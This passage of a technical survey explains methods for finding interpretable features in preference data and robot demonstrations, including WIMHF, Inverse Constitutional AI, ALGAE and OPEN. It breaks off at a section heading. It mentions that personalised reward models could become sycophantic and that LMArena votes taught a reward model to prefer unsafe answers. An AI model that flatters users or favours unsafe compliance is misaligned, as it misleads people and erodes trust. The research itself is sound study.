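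It is also hard to rule out a feature that nobody should want rewarded when the features have no names. Barreto and colleagues warn that personalised models could become sycophantic and reinforce people's existing views. If one feature measured flattery, a developer could set its weight to zero for everyone, but flattery may be spread across 32 unnamed features, with no single weight to change.

They suggest adding hand-written features for agreed standards such as safety and factuality, which would at least give some of the weights a clear meaning. But a learned feature can overlap with a hand-written one and counteract it. For some of Katz and colleagues' drivers, the learned feature favoured turning right, and the weight on the hand-written heading feature was high enough to cancel this. Someone who looked only at that weight would have overestimated how much those drivers cared about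 heading.

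## Describing in words the features found in preference data

A network that learns features from comparisons can predict people's choices without anyone knowing what its outputs measure. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces WIMHF, a method for finding features that a person can read. It takes an existing dataset of people's choices between two responses, produces short descriptions of features, such as "uses emojis", and estimates how much each feature raises or lowers a response's chance of being chosen.

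### Splitting a difference into a few parts

The program first turns each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The embeddings here contain 1,536 numbers. The program then subtracts response B's embedding from response A's, which gives a list that represents how the two responses differ. A person can't interpret this list because each concept affects many of the numbers at once.

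A sparse autoencoder separates the concepts. An autoencoder is a neural network that converts its input into a set of intermediate values, called features, and then approximately rebuilds the input from them. In a sparse autoencoder, only a few features can be nonzero for any one input. To rebuild the input, the network multiplies each feature by a fixed direction, which is a list of numbers as long as the input, and adds the results.

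Suppose that embeddings had only three numbers, that the direction for emojis was (1, 1, 0), and that the direction for bulleted lists was (0, 1, 1). A pair with the difference (2, 1, −1) then splits into two parts:

(2, 1, −1) = 2 × (1, 1, 0) − 1 × (0, 1, 1)

The emoji feature is 2, so response A uses more emojis. The list feature is −1, so response B uses more lists.

The autoencoder has to learn the directions as well as the values. The usual training loss, which *SteerRM* (2026) sets out, is

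loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|zⱼ|

Here x is the input, x̂ is the reconstruction, zⱼ is the value of feature j, and λ sets the strength of the penalty for using features. Movva and colleagues instead enforce sparsity by keeping only the 4B strongest feature values in each batch of B pairs and setting the rest to zero, so a pair uses four of the 32 features on average.

Sparsity partly solves the problem of unnamed features that mix brevity with politeness. If two responses differ only in brevity, a network with a brevity feature needs one nonzero value to describe the difference, while a network with two mixed features needs two. Training therefore favours the separate features. But if the brief responses in a dataset are nearly always the blunt ones too, a single feature can describe both differences with one nonzero value instead of two, so training doesn't push the autoencoder to separate them.

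The autoencoder's features describe how the responses in a dataset differ, which Movva and colleagues call *measurable preferences*. It is trained without data on which response people chose. If both responses in every pair are equally polite, the dataset can't show whether anyone cares about politeness.

The limit of 32 features is a compromise. With 128 features, a larger share were duplicates or had no reliable description, and predictions of people's choices did not improve. On one dataset, though, the larger set contained 72 distinct, describable features, compared with 24 in the smaller set, so a list of 32 can leave out real differences.

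### Putting a feature into words and checking the words

To describe a feature, the program samples five pairs from the top 5% of the feature's values and asks GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, what distinguishes the two responses. It does this five times with different samples.

A smaller model then tests each description on 300 pairs that were not used to write it. The model marks which response fits the description better (+1 for A, −1 for B, 0 for neither), and the program correlates these marks with the feature's values. The program keeps the description with the highest correlation and drops the feature if that correlation could easily be due to chance.

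On average, 19.6 of the 32 features passed. When Movva and colleagues replaced the autoencoder with principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the main directions of variation, only 4.9 passed, so sparsity seems to make features easier to describe. But the test is lenient, because with 300 pairs a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass. The average correlation was 0.33, so many descriptions are only a rough guide to what the feature measures. Movva and colleagues advise reading example pairs before relying on a description.

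The last step brings in people's choices. For each feature, the program fits

P(A over B) = σ(α + βⱼzⱼ + γℓ)

where σ is the same function as in the reward-feature model, and ℓ is the difference in word count. Because zⱼ already measures a difference between the responses, βⱼ acts as the feature's weight in a linear reward. The word count is there because people often favour longer responses, and without it many features would stand in for length. Movva and colleagues convert each weight into a change in *win rate*, the predicted chance that a response with the feature wins. A feature that predicts choices in this way is an *expressed preference*.

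### What the 84% and the 67% measure

Movva and colleagues report that the features achieve 84% of the signal available from the full embeddings and 67% of the signal from a reward model. These percentages compare how far each model's AUC rises above 0.5, the score for guessing. AUC is the probability that a model gives the first response a higher chance of winning in a pair where it won than in a pair where it lost.

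| Dataset | AUC of the 32 features | AUC of the embeddings | AUC of the reward model | Features' share of the reward model's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |

The 67% is the average of the last column. The paper analyses seven datasets, but these five alone reproduce both published averages. The reward model is a three-billion-parameter language model that Movva and colleagues trained on each dataset's choices.

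Results on individual datasets vary widely around the average. On LMArena, the features predict choices almost as well as the reward model does. On HH-RLHF, they miss most of the signal that the reward model captures, perhaps because they don't take the prompt into account and so can't measure whether a response suits the question. The figures also apply only to subjective conversations, because Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions.

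These percentages describe the features' numerical values. They don't show how well someone could predict choices from the written descriptions, which match the values only loosely.

### Comparing the features with people's own reasons

Some of the people who judged responses for Community Alignment also wrote down why they preferred one. Movva and colleagues asked GPT-5 whether each of 5,000 written reasons mentioned any of the features that were nonzero for that pair of responses, usually about four. GPT-5 found a match for 60.4% of the reasons, compared with 33.3% when checked against four random features that were zero for the pair.

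This shows that the features cover things people talk about, but it is only weak evidence that they explain people's choices. GPT-5 was told to ignore direction, so if someone gave a list as a reason for liking a response, that reason would match a feature for avoiding lists. People also tend to mention something that differs between the two responses, and the nonzero features are by construction the ones that differ. A match could therefore occur even if the feature had no influence on the choice.

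### Different tastes in different datasets

Across the datasets, people tended to prefer direct, relevant answers and structured formatting. In the Community Alignment dataset, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered an answer's win rate by 48 percentage points.

Most other preferences were specific to a dataset. To compare the datasets, Movva and colleagues chose a set of general features and had a language model judge which response in each pair showed more of each feature, using 10,000 pairs per dataset. Several features made a response more likely to be preferred in some datasets and less likely in others.

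| Feature | Raises the win rate | Lowers the win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A flippant joke in place of substantive advice | Reddit, LMArena | HH-RLHF |
| A critical stance that stresses harms | Reddit | Community Alignment |
| An informal, expressive tone | LMArena | PRISM |

The datasets differ in setting and instructions as well as in people, so their conflict over humour does not show that Reddit users have a different sense of humour from paid annotators. The Reddit data compare comments by their upvotes, whereas in part of HH-RLHF annotators had to pick the less harmful of two responses to prompts designed to elicit harm. The conflict matters to developers whatever its cause, because they often mix such datasets to train one model, and the opposing preferences may then cancel out or have unexpected effects.

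The way developers generate responses also limits what a dataset can reveal. Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment had the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models and differ mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. For Community Alignment, one model wrote four responses with deliberately diverse values, so the features in that dataset concern content, such as social justice or practical advice.

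### Votes against refusals, and what happens when they are reversed

LMArena is a website where visitors put their own prompts to two language models and vote for the better answer. Refusing the request had the largest effect of any feature there, lowering the win rate by 31 percentage points. In the pairs where this feature was strongest, one response typically refused a sexual or harmful request and the other complied. Avoiding sexual content lowered the win rate by 14 points, even after Movva and colleagues controlled for refusals.

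They then reversed the recorded choice in up to 1,000 of the pairs with the strongest refusal feature and trained a reward model on the result. On the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, accuracy rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, a gain of 37 percentage points that the paper reports as "+37%". Guessing would score 25%, so the original data had taught the reward model to prefer unsafe answers. The corrected model still failed on more than half the questions. Its scores on other skills, such as mathematics and following instructions, changed by no more than the margin of error.

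Reversing the same votes also changed LMArena's ranking of language models. The ratings of 16 out of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

The experiment is good evidence that describing a feature can help a developer find the comparisons responsible for a problem. But it replaces the voters' judgement with the developer's, and the feature covers a broad range of cases. One of the paper's examples of an unsafe response is a darkly comic interview with a plane crash survivor who has apparently eaten the other passengers. Some people would consider refusing to write it overcautious, and reversing many votes for responses like this could teach a model to avoid dark fiction.

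### Personal weights on one named feature

On Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues also estimated how much each feature's weight varies between people. They modelled the weights as normally distributed:

βⱼₐ ~ N(βⱼ, τⱼ²)

Here βⱼₐ is person a's weight on feature j, βⱼ is the average weight, and τⱼ measures how much people disagree. Writing in paragraphs instead of lists divided people most, with a τ of 0.42. No other feature had a τ above 0.22. The average weight for writing in paragraphs was −0.37, so most people prefer lists, but by the model's estimate, 18% prefer paragraphs.

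The researchers then personalised only this weight and kept the others the same for everyone. With 16 conversations from each person, the AUC on that person's remaining choices rose by 1.1%. When there were only a few conversations to learn from, choosing those whose responses differed most on the feature gave larger gains.

The gain is small, but Eldagla and colleagues found no reliable benefit when they personalised more broadly on the same dataset. One likely reason is that a few conversations can be used to estimate a single weight far better than a whole set of weights. Because the feature has a description, a developer can also decide that it is safe to personalise formatting but not political content.

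### Asking a language model for the principles directly

An earlier method skips the autoencoder. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, ask a language model to propose principles that explain people's choices. The name refers to constitutional AI, in which developers write a list of principles (a constitution) and a language model judges responses by it. The inverse problem starts from the judgements and looks for the constitution c, of at most n principles, that best reproduces them:

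maximise agreement(p, p_M(c)) subject to |c| ≤ n

Here p is the set of people's choices and p_M(c) is the set of choices that language model M makes when it follows c. The method has five steps:

1. A language model reads one comparison, including the person's choice, and proposes several principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
2. The program groups similar principles by their embeddings.
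3. It keeps one principle at random from each group.
4. A language model applies each principle to every comparison and answers that it favours the first response, favours the second, or isn't relevant.
5. The program discards principles that do more harm than good or that apply to less than 10% of the data, and ranks the rest by correct minus incorrect answers.

The top principles, usually five, form the constitution.

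Findeis and colleagues tested this on AlpacaEval, a dataset of 648 comparisons. When GPT-4o followed a constitution derived from 65 of them, it predicted other choices about as well as it did without one. GPT-4o already shared most of the annotators' preferences, so the principles added little. The researchers therefore reversed every choice and repeated the test. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed choices without a constitution and 66% with one. On the full dataset, the figures were 34% and 61%.

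The method can therefore recover preferences that differ from the language model's, at least when they are this simple. Reversing GPT-4o's own answers would have matched about 73% of the choices in the smaller test, more than the constitution did. The fourth and fifth steps matter most. Without them, agreement fell from 66% to 41%, so the model's untested explanations did worse than guessing.

Unlike the percentages for WIMHF, these figures test the written principles themselves, because the language model sees only the principles and the two responses. But where the principles are vague, the model's own biases also affect its choices, so high agreement doesn't prove that the principles produced it.

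Movva and colleagues compared WIMHF with Inverse Constitutional AI on five datasets, using each method's ten strongest features per dataset. When they fitted each set of ten together, 43 of WIMHF's 50 features were statistically significant predictors of people's choices, compared with 28 of 50 for Inverse Constitutional AI. Inverse Constitutional AI tended to produce broad principles about creativity or clarity, and it did not produce a feature for LMArena users' votes against refusals. WIMHF's own developers ran the comparison, and it favors features that don't overlap, which Inverse Constitutional AI doesn't aim to produce. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, Inverse Constitutional AI did at least as well as WIMHF.

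Neither method can show that a dataset is free of a bias. *UNMASK* (2026) describes another automatic search, which rediscovered preferences about length and formatting in RewardBench 2, although these weren't specified in advance. On one part of the benchmark, none of its 95 candidate features was significant. This could mean either that there was no preference to find or that the candidate features couldn't express it.

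### Can people use the descriptions?

Three machine learning researchers rated the strongest WIMHF features and found all 47 interpretable and 41 helpful. Such ratings may be a poor guide to whether a description is useful in practice, judging by *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026). In it, Yan, Yu and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find behaviours that became more or less common as a language model learned to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation.

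Three experts rated most of the grouped features helpful and interpretable. Of the 29 grouped features, 26 significantly improved language models' accuracy in identifying which of two excerpts came from later in training.

Yan and colleagues then gave the same kind of task to 32 people. Seven of the 12 descriptions that came from autoencoder features raised people's accuracy, and five lowered it. Five of the six descriptions that a language model wrote from summaries of the games also lowered it. A description about negotiating in foreign languages raised the language models' accuracy by 34 percentage points but lowered people's by 28. Several of the excerpts that people saw contained no foreign language, so they could not apply the description to them.

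The results for individual descriptions are noisy because there were only 277 answers across 18 descriptions. All the reported changes use the same baseline accuracy of 48%, so some may reflect how hard the particular excerpts were. The task also involved game transcripts, not preferences. Still, the study is a reason to doubt that expert ratings and tests by language models can substitute for a test with users. Movva and colleagues didn't run such a test for preference data, which would measure whether people predict others' choices better with a feature's description than without it.

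### Predicting a choice and stating a value

On Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered a response's win rate by 34 percentage points. Judging by the examples, people were probably rejecting answers to a question they hadn't asked. One person asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the losing response recommended renting or buying second-hand to be eco-friendly. Hostility to environmental concerns seems a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically left or centre. A reward model trained on these choices could still learn to give lower scores to responses that mention sustainability, even when the user asks about it.

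Neither method establishes that a feature caused anyone's choice. Findeis and colleagues add that very different constitutions can fit the same choices equally well. A better test would change one aspect of a response, keep the rest the same, and see whether the choice changes. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes work that does this with reward models. Doing it with people would require new comparisons, because existing datasets rarely contain two responses that differ in only one respect.

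People might reject a feature even if it does cause their choices. For example, the position of the stockings influenced choices in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment, but rewarding position would be absurd. Length may be another such feature. The principle of selecting the response that is "overly lengthy and lacks brevity" predicted 57% of the relevant choices on LMArena and 58% on PRISM, yet few people would ask for overly long answers.

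It is sometimes hard to tell whether a feature is a bias or a reasonable preference. Findeis and colleagues found that annotators on two datasets tended to favour responses that took a definite stance without nuance. This could be a bias towards confidence, though they point out that people may have been reacting against language models that hedge too much. *BiasReducer* (2026) reserves one feature each for length, sycophancy and confidence so that a developer can reduce their influence on a reward model. If the preference for confidence was a reasonable reaction to hedging, reducing its influence would remove something people wanted.

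The choices alone can't settle such cases. Somebody has to tell people what their choices seem to reward and ask whether they want more of it. A written description makes it possible to ask, but neither Movva and colleagues nor Findeis and colleagues asked the annotators. The voters on LMArena might well say they meant to vote against refusals, and the developer would then have to decide openly whether to overrule them.

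## Letting a language model name the feature a demonstration reveals

Findeis and colleagues had a language model read two texts and propose why a person preferred one of them. In *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) had a language model compare two robot trajectories. In their method, ALGAE, the model names a feature that the robot's reward lacks and writes the code to compute it, and inverse reinforcement learning then sets the feature's weight. The person only has to demonstrate the task, whereas giving feature traces requires them to know which feature is missing and move the arm to show it.

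### The loop

ALGAE starts with a few demonstrations and one feature, the distance to the goal. It then repeats six steps.

1. The program fits the weights on its current features to the demonstrations.
2. It finds the trajectory with the highest reward under those weights.
3. It compares this trajectory with one of the demonstrations and stops if they are close enough.
4. Otherwise, it gives the language model GPT-4o both trajectories, a description of the task and scene, and the names of the features it already has. The prompt calls the demonstration correct and the robot's trajectory incorrect, and requests one new feature that explains the difference.
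5. GPT-4o writes code that computes the feature from the raw state.
6. The program adds the feature to the set and returns to step 1.

A demonstration on its own has many possible explanations. The robot's best trajectory already reflects everything the current reward can express, so the differences between it and the demonstration point to what the reward leaves out. Peng and colleagues add that a language model can interpret a trajectory more easily than a list of weights.

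The formal goal is to find the features φ and weights θ (theta) that are most probable given the demonstrations, improving one while holding the other fixed. With the features fixed, the method fits the weights in the ordinary way. No formula gives the probability of a feature set, so the method treats GPT-4o's answer as a sample from that distribution. A single sample may not be the most probable feature, and the program never removes a feature after adding it.

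### Two rounds with a coffee cup

Suppose a person carries the cup around the laptop and keeps it upright, but the robot's only feature is distance to the goal. Peng and colleagues tested ALGAE with the laptop and cup-orientation features missing. The table and code below show how such a run could go.

| Robot's features | Robot's best trajectory | Feature that GPT-4o names |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to goal | Straight over the laptop, cup tilted | Distance to laptop |
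| Distance to goal, distance to laptop | Around the laptop, cup tilted | Uprightness of the cup |
| All three | Around the laptop, cup upright | None, because the loop stops |

In the first round, the two trajectories differ in both respects, but the prompt asks for only one feature. If GPT-4o names the laptop, its code has to find the right entries in a state of 97 numbers. These are seven joint angles, a nine-number rotation matrix for each of seven joints, the positions of those joints, and the positions of the person and the laptop. Counting from zero and treating the last joint as the gripper, the code is:

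```python
def distance_to_laptop(state):
    dx = state[88] - state[94]
    dy = state[89] - state[95]
    return (dx**2 + dy**2) ** 0.5
```

The demonstrations stay further from the laptop than the old reward predicts, so the fit gives this distance a positive weight and the robot's best path bends around the laptop. The demonstrations determine the sign of the weight, so GPT-4o doesn't have to work out whether the person wants the cup near the laptop or far from it.

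Tilt is now the main difference between the two trajectories. The code for uprightness can be a single line, but it has to return the right one of entries 67 to 69, which measure how far each of the gripper's three axes points upwards. The right entry is 1 when the cup is upright and 0 when it is on its side, and which entry that is depends on how the gripper holds the cup. Once the program has fitted a weight to it, the robot keeps the cup upright on its way around the laptop.

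In the experiments with two missing features, on this arm and in a grid world, the robot's score improved with each round.

### Grid worlds, a simulated arm and Spot

Peng and colleagues first removed one feature at a time. In three 5×5 grid worlds, the robot had to avoid a stove, avoid lava or reach water, with irrelevant objects such as a ball nearby. On a simulated seven-joint Jaco arm, the missing feature was distance from the laptop, height above the table, the cup's orientation or distance from the person. In the test scenes, either the goal was new or the relevant object was in a new place.

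They compared ALGAE with three other ways of getting a reward. The first learned it directly from the raw state. The second had GPT-4o propose all the features at once from the task description, then fitted the weights. The third had GPT-4o propose the weights as well. The scores below are for new goals, on a scale from 0 for the worst possible trajectory under the true reward to 1 for the best.

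| Missing feature | ALGAE | All features at once | Features and weights from GPT-4o | Raw state | Random trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stove (grid) | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Lava (grid) | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Water (grid) | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Laptop (arm) | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Height above table (arm) | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
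| Cup orientation (arm) | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Person (arm) | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.38 |

Learning from the raw state worked no better than picking a trajectory at random, as one would expect from a flexible method with little data. For distance from the person, GPT-4o's own features and weights did as well as ALGAE, contrary to the claim in the paper's text that ALGAE did best on every feature. They also tied with ALGAE, at 0.53, when the person had moved. On the arm, ALGAE's gain was clearest for the laptop. For height above the table, the standard errors are 0.12 for ALGAE and 0.16 for asking for everything at once, so the gap of 0.17 could easily be noise.

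The last experiments used Spot, a legged robot with an arm, in a room with a watering can, a plant pot, an apple, a towel and a textbook. A person steered it through three demonstrations of each task. The missing features were distance to the watering can before gripping it, the right height for watering the plant, and distance from the textbook while carrying a wet rag. ALGAE beat the features and weights that GPT-4o generated on its own, by a larger margin than in simulation. GPT-4o had included the robot's position relative to every object in the room, including irrelevant ones.

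Part of the advantage on the watering task probably came from the feature itself, which is the hand's distance from the height the person demonstrated. A model that never sees the demonstration can only guess that height. The tests on Spot didn't include the version that proposes all features at once and then fits the weights. The researchers also restricted the robot to poses near safe zones, so a badly wrong reward could do less damage.

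### What asking for everything at once isolates

Asking GPT-4o for all the features at once gives it the same task description and scene but no pair of trajectories to contrast. Both methods then fit the weights to demonstrations. Peng and colleagues therefore use this version to measure how well GPT-4o does with general knowledge alone, and they attribute its lower scores to the many irrelevant features it proposes. On the arm, this version averaged 0.54 for new goals, slightly below the 0.59 achieved when GPT-4o also guessed the weights. Fitting the weights helps little if the demonstrations happen to correlate with many of the proposed features.

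The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the contrast, because ALGAE also gets more than one attempt. After each round, the experimenters checked the robot's trajectory against the true features, and GPT-4o got another attempt if the two didn't match. The one-shot versions had no such check, so some of ALGAE's advantage may come from the feedback that an answer was wrong. Running the loop with the same check but no demonstration in the prompt would show how much the contrast adds.

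### A wrong name and wrong code

GPT-4o can fail by naming the wrong feature or by writing faulty code for the right one. Peng and colleagues report only the final score, not how often each step failed. The near-perfect scores in the grid worlds imply that both steps worked there. On the arm, the score of 0.68 for height above the table could come from either error or from badly fitted weights.

A coding error is harder to undo than a naming error. If GPT-4o names distance from the person when the laptop was what mattered, the robot gains an irrelevant feature, but GPT-4o can still name the laptop in the next round. If it names the laptop but its code includes height in the distance, a cup held a metre above the keyboard counts as a metre away, and the robot may learn to lift the cup over the laptop instead of going around it. "Distance to laptop" is then on the list of known features, so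 the prompt tells GPT-4o to give a different one, and the loop has no step for repairing code.

*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) tests code more directly. A language model writes a whole reward function from demonstrations, without a description of the task. GRACE scores each function by how well it separates states in expert demonstrations from other states, shows the model the states that the function misclassified, and keeps the best revisions. This can repair faulty code, and the score doesn't require the true reward.

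With eight demonstrations per task, GRACE's code separated the two kinds of state perfectly in BabyAI, a set of small maze tasks. But in one new task, opening a matching door, an agent trained with that code as its reward succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 79% for an agent trained on the true reward. Code can therefore separate the states in the available data and still be a poor reward to learn from.

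Sapora and colleagues also found that the method performed poorly on a simulated humanoid body, probably because language models have trouble reasoning over long arrays of numbers. Each trajectory of ALGAE's arm is an array of 2,037 numbers, compared with 18 in the grid worlds, so the same difficulty may explain some of the arm's lower scores.

### How much people still supply

ALGAE can find and define missing features without a person naming or programming them. People still supplied the demonstrations, described the task and decided which objects the description would mention, so Peng and colleagues' phrase "without any human input" is true only of naming and programming the features.

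These choices can make the naming step much easier. The arm's prompt listed a person, a laptop and a tabletop, and described the cup as fragile and "at risk of slipping". Those details point directly to the four features in the test. The published prompt for Spot required a feature computed only from the arm's rotation and the positions of the plant, the robot and its arm. The room contained several other objects, but the plant was the only one the feature could use.

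The rule for stopping the loop is a larger problem. In simulation, the program stopped when

‖φ\*(τ_robot) − φ\*(τ_person)‖ < ε

Here φ\* is the list of true features, τ_robot is the robot's best trajectory, τ_person is the demonstration, and ε (epsilon) is a small threshold. A deployed robot doesn't have φ\*, which is why it needs ALGAE.

The obvious substitutes don't work well. The robot could compare the trajectories on the features it already has, but fitting the weights tends to make them match on those features, so the loop would often stop too early. It could compare raw positions, but then it would keep looking for new features if it went left around the laptop and the person went right, even if the person didn't mind which side it took. A better option is to check for a low β, which Bobu and colleagues treat as a sign that no reward in the feature set explains the person's behaviour.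 This check still won't always reveal a missing feature, because another feature may happen to fit the behaviour.

Peng and colleagues suggest that ideally a person would judge whether the robot is doing what they want. That makes the method practical but brings a person back into every round. Judging whether a trajectory looks right is still much easier than naming or programming a feature.

The person's demonstration also has to reveal the concern, and it may not when the feature is poorly taught. If the person wasn't paying attention to the laptop and carried the cup over it, the robot's trajectory would do the same, and GPT-4o would have no difference to explain. The prompts for the grid worlds and the arm also require GPT-4o to base its answer on visible objects, so it is unlikely to identify a concern about something out of sight, such as a baby asleep in the next room.

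### Choosing which parts of a scene to keep

ALGAE developed from a simpler use of language models in *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024). That method learns to imitate demonstrated actions and has no reward function. The language model selects which parts of the scene the robot should see.

The program first turns an image into a list of objects and colours. It then gives GPT-4 the instruction and asks a yes-or-no question about each object type or colour, one at a time. For "something that can hold water", it should keep pans, bowls and containers. Finally, the program converts the answers into a mask that blanks out everything in the image except the relevant objects, and the robot learns from the masked images.

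In simulated tasks with 29 kinds of object and 81 colours and textures, the masks were similar to ones that people designed, took a fraction of the time to make, and led to similarly good performance. They also made the robot less sensitive to distracting objects. The simulator supplied perfect object labels, which a camera wouldn't provide.

GPT-4 makes its choices from the instruction alone, so it can't pick up a concern that shows only in what the person did. If it also wrongly rejects an object, such as the obstacle in a sweeping task, the robot can't see that object and so can't avoid it. Two variants address these problems. In one, a person reviews GPT-4's choices and adds or removes features. In the other, the robot learns from the original image together with the masked one.

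*Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) is closer to ALGAE. It asks a language model which hidden preference could explain a change in the person's behaviour, then uses the answer to decide what to keep in the abstraction. Unlike ALGAE, it can also question the person when the model is uncertain.

### Masks that tolerate mistakes

*Masked IRL* (inverse reinforcement learning; Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) brings masks into reward learning and makes errors in the masks less harmful. A neural network takes an instruction and a state of 19 numbers, and outputs a reward. For each instruction and demonstration, GPT-4o produces a mask that marks which of the 19 numbers matter. If the instruction is "stay away from the laptop", the mask should keep the positions of the gripper and the laptop.

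The program doesn't delete the other numbers. It adds random noise to them one at a time and penalises the network whenever the reward changes:

loss = demonstration loss + λ × average of Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) |r(s⁽ʲ⁾) − r(s)|

Here mⱼ is 1 if number j matters and 0 if it doesn't, s⁽ʲ⁾ is the state s with noise added to number j, r is the reward for the given instruction, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose noise in the person's position changes the reward from 2.0 to 2.3 when the instruction concerns only the laptop. This adds 0.3 to the penalty, so training makes the network less sensitive to that position. If GPT-4o masks a number that matters, the network can still learn to use it from the demonstrations.

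In simulation, preferences about five features could combine in 242 ways. The researchers sampled from these combinations, training the network on 40 preferences and then fine-tuning it on 30 test preferences. A network with the same instructions but no masks needed 4.7 times as much data on average to do as well. Deleting the masked numbers worked well with perfect masks but poorly with GPT-4o's, especially as the number of demonstrations grew.

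Hwang and colleagues also used a contrast like ALGAE's to interpret vague instructions. For an instruction such as "stay away", they gave the newer GPT-5 the demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points, and asked what the person meant. GPT-5's answers included the right interpretation 76.4% of the time. The right answer was always one of a few possibilities (closeness to or distance from the table, the laptop or the person), so guessing would have been right about 40% of the time. This measures naming directly, which ALGAE's results don't, but in a small and tidy scene.

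They also measured the masks' precision (the share of numbers marked as relevant that are relevant) and recall (the share of relevant numbers that the masks keep).

| Instruction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| Vague, then clarified by GPT-5 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Clear from the start | 0.79 | 1.00 |

When the instruction was clear, GPT-4o kept everything relevant, but about a fifth of what it marked as relevant was irrelevant. Clarifying a vague instruction removed many false positives and had little effect on recall. The improvements in learned rewards from clarification are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers ran GPT-5 five times and trained on its most accurate set of answers.

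On a real robot arm, two experts gave 1,200 demonstrations covering 50 preferences. The researchers measured regret, the gap in true reward between the best available trajectory and the one chosen using the learned reward. Compared with the network without masks, perfect masks reduced regret by 59.4%, and GPT-4o's masks, which contained mistakes, reduced it by 44.8%.

Masked IRL avoids ALGAE's coding step because the network learns its own function of the relevant numbers. The drawback is that a person can see which numbers matter but not how the reward uses them.

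### Naming hidden goals with newer models

*Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) presents a more demanding test of naming, with 500 generated planning problems in which a simulated person wants several things but tells the robot only some of them. The language model sees the plan the person expects the robot to follow, as well as the person's and the robot's differing beliefs about the starting situation, and has to name every goal. As in ALGAE, it must infer unstated goals from the behaviour the person has in mind.

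Qwen3.5-27B, an open model released well after GPT-4o, did best overall. With the better of two prompts, it named 44% to 75% of the hidden goals, depending on the type of problem. In 15% to 56% of cases, it found all the hidden goals and added no false ones. Across all problem types, 5% to 25% of its answers included goals the person didn't have.

These small models can run on a single graphics card, and the largest current models would probably do better. The task is also harder than ALGAE's in one respect, because several goals can be missing at once and the model gets only one attempt. Neither Sikes and Sreedharan nor Hwang and colleagues reran ALGAE, so neither study shows how much a newer model would improve ALGAE's naming or code.

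None of the models asked the person a question unless prompted to. When Sikes and Sreedharan prompted them to ask, and had another language model answer for the person, accuracy rose substantially on some types of problem.

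## Questioning users about features a language model proposed

A news recommender has no demonstrations to compare with its own behaviour, but it can ask readers questions. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for this called OPEN. A language model lists the features to ask about, and a Bayesian model estimates how much each reader cares about them. Bayesian methods choose questions well but need to be given the relevant features, which a language model can name. The language model isn't used to choose the questions because language models are poor at tracking their own uncertainty.

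### How OPEN divides the work

1. GPT-4 reads a description of the task and lists ten topics that an article may or may not cover, ranked by how likely they are to interest people. The ten included politics and current affairs, food and cooking, and sports and recreation.
2. The program turns the ranking into a starting belief about the reader's weights. Each weight has a bell-shaped distribution around zero, and its spread is proportional to 1.2 − 0.12i for the topic at rank i. If i starts at zero, the last topic has a tenth of the first topic's spread, so the program needs more evidence before it gives that topic a large weight.
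3. The program considers questions in which each option combines two topics. Ten topics make 45 such options and 990 pairs of options. It picks the pair with the highest information gain.
4. GPT-4 puts the pair into ordinary words and invents a headline and a one-sentence description for each option.
5. The reader picks an option, and the program updates its belief.
6. To predict a choice between real articles, a language model rates each article on the ten topics, and the program applies the Bradley–Terry model.

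An exact update is infeasible with ten continuous weights, so the program keeps a sample of candidate weight vectors, which Handa and colleagues call personas. After the user answers a question, the program gives more influence to the personas that predicted the answer, fits a normal distribution to the reweighted sample, and draws new personas from that distribution.

### One answer, worked through

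Suppose there are only two features, science and sport, and four candidate weight vectors, all equally probable at first. The program asks the reader to choose between a science article and a sport article, and she picks science. Using Bayes' rule, the program multiplies each candidate's probability by the chance that a reader with those weights would pick science, then rescales the results to add up to one.

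| Weights (science, sport) | Before | Chance of picking science | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| (0, 2) | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| (1, 1) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| (−1, −1) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.25 |

Before the answer, the program estimated a 50% chance that she would choose science over sport next time. It now estimates 65%. If she picks science again, the first candidate's probability rises to 0.60.

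The last two candidates stay equally likely however many of these questions she answers, because a reader who likes both topics and a reader who dislikes both make the same choices. OPEN's real questions have the same limitation. Each option always contains two topics, so raising all ten weights by the same amount doesn't change the probability of any answer. This matters when a real article fits none of the topics and scores zero. The reader would prefer it to a politics article if her weight on politics is below zero, but her answers show only how that weight compares with the others.

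### Five minutes of questions about the news

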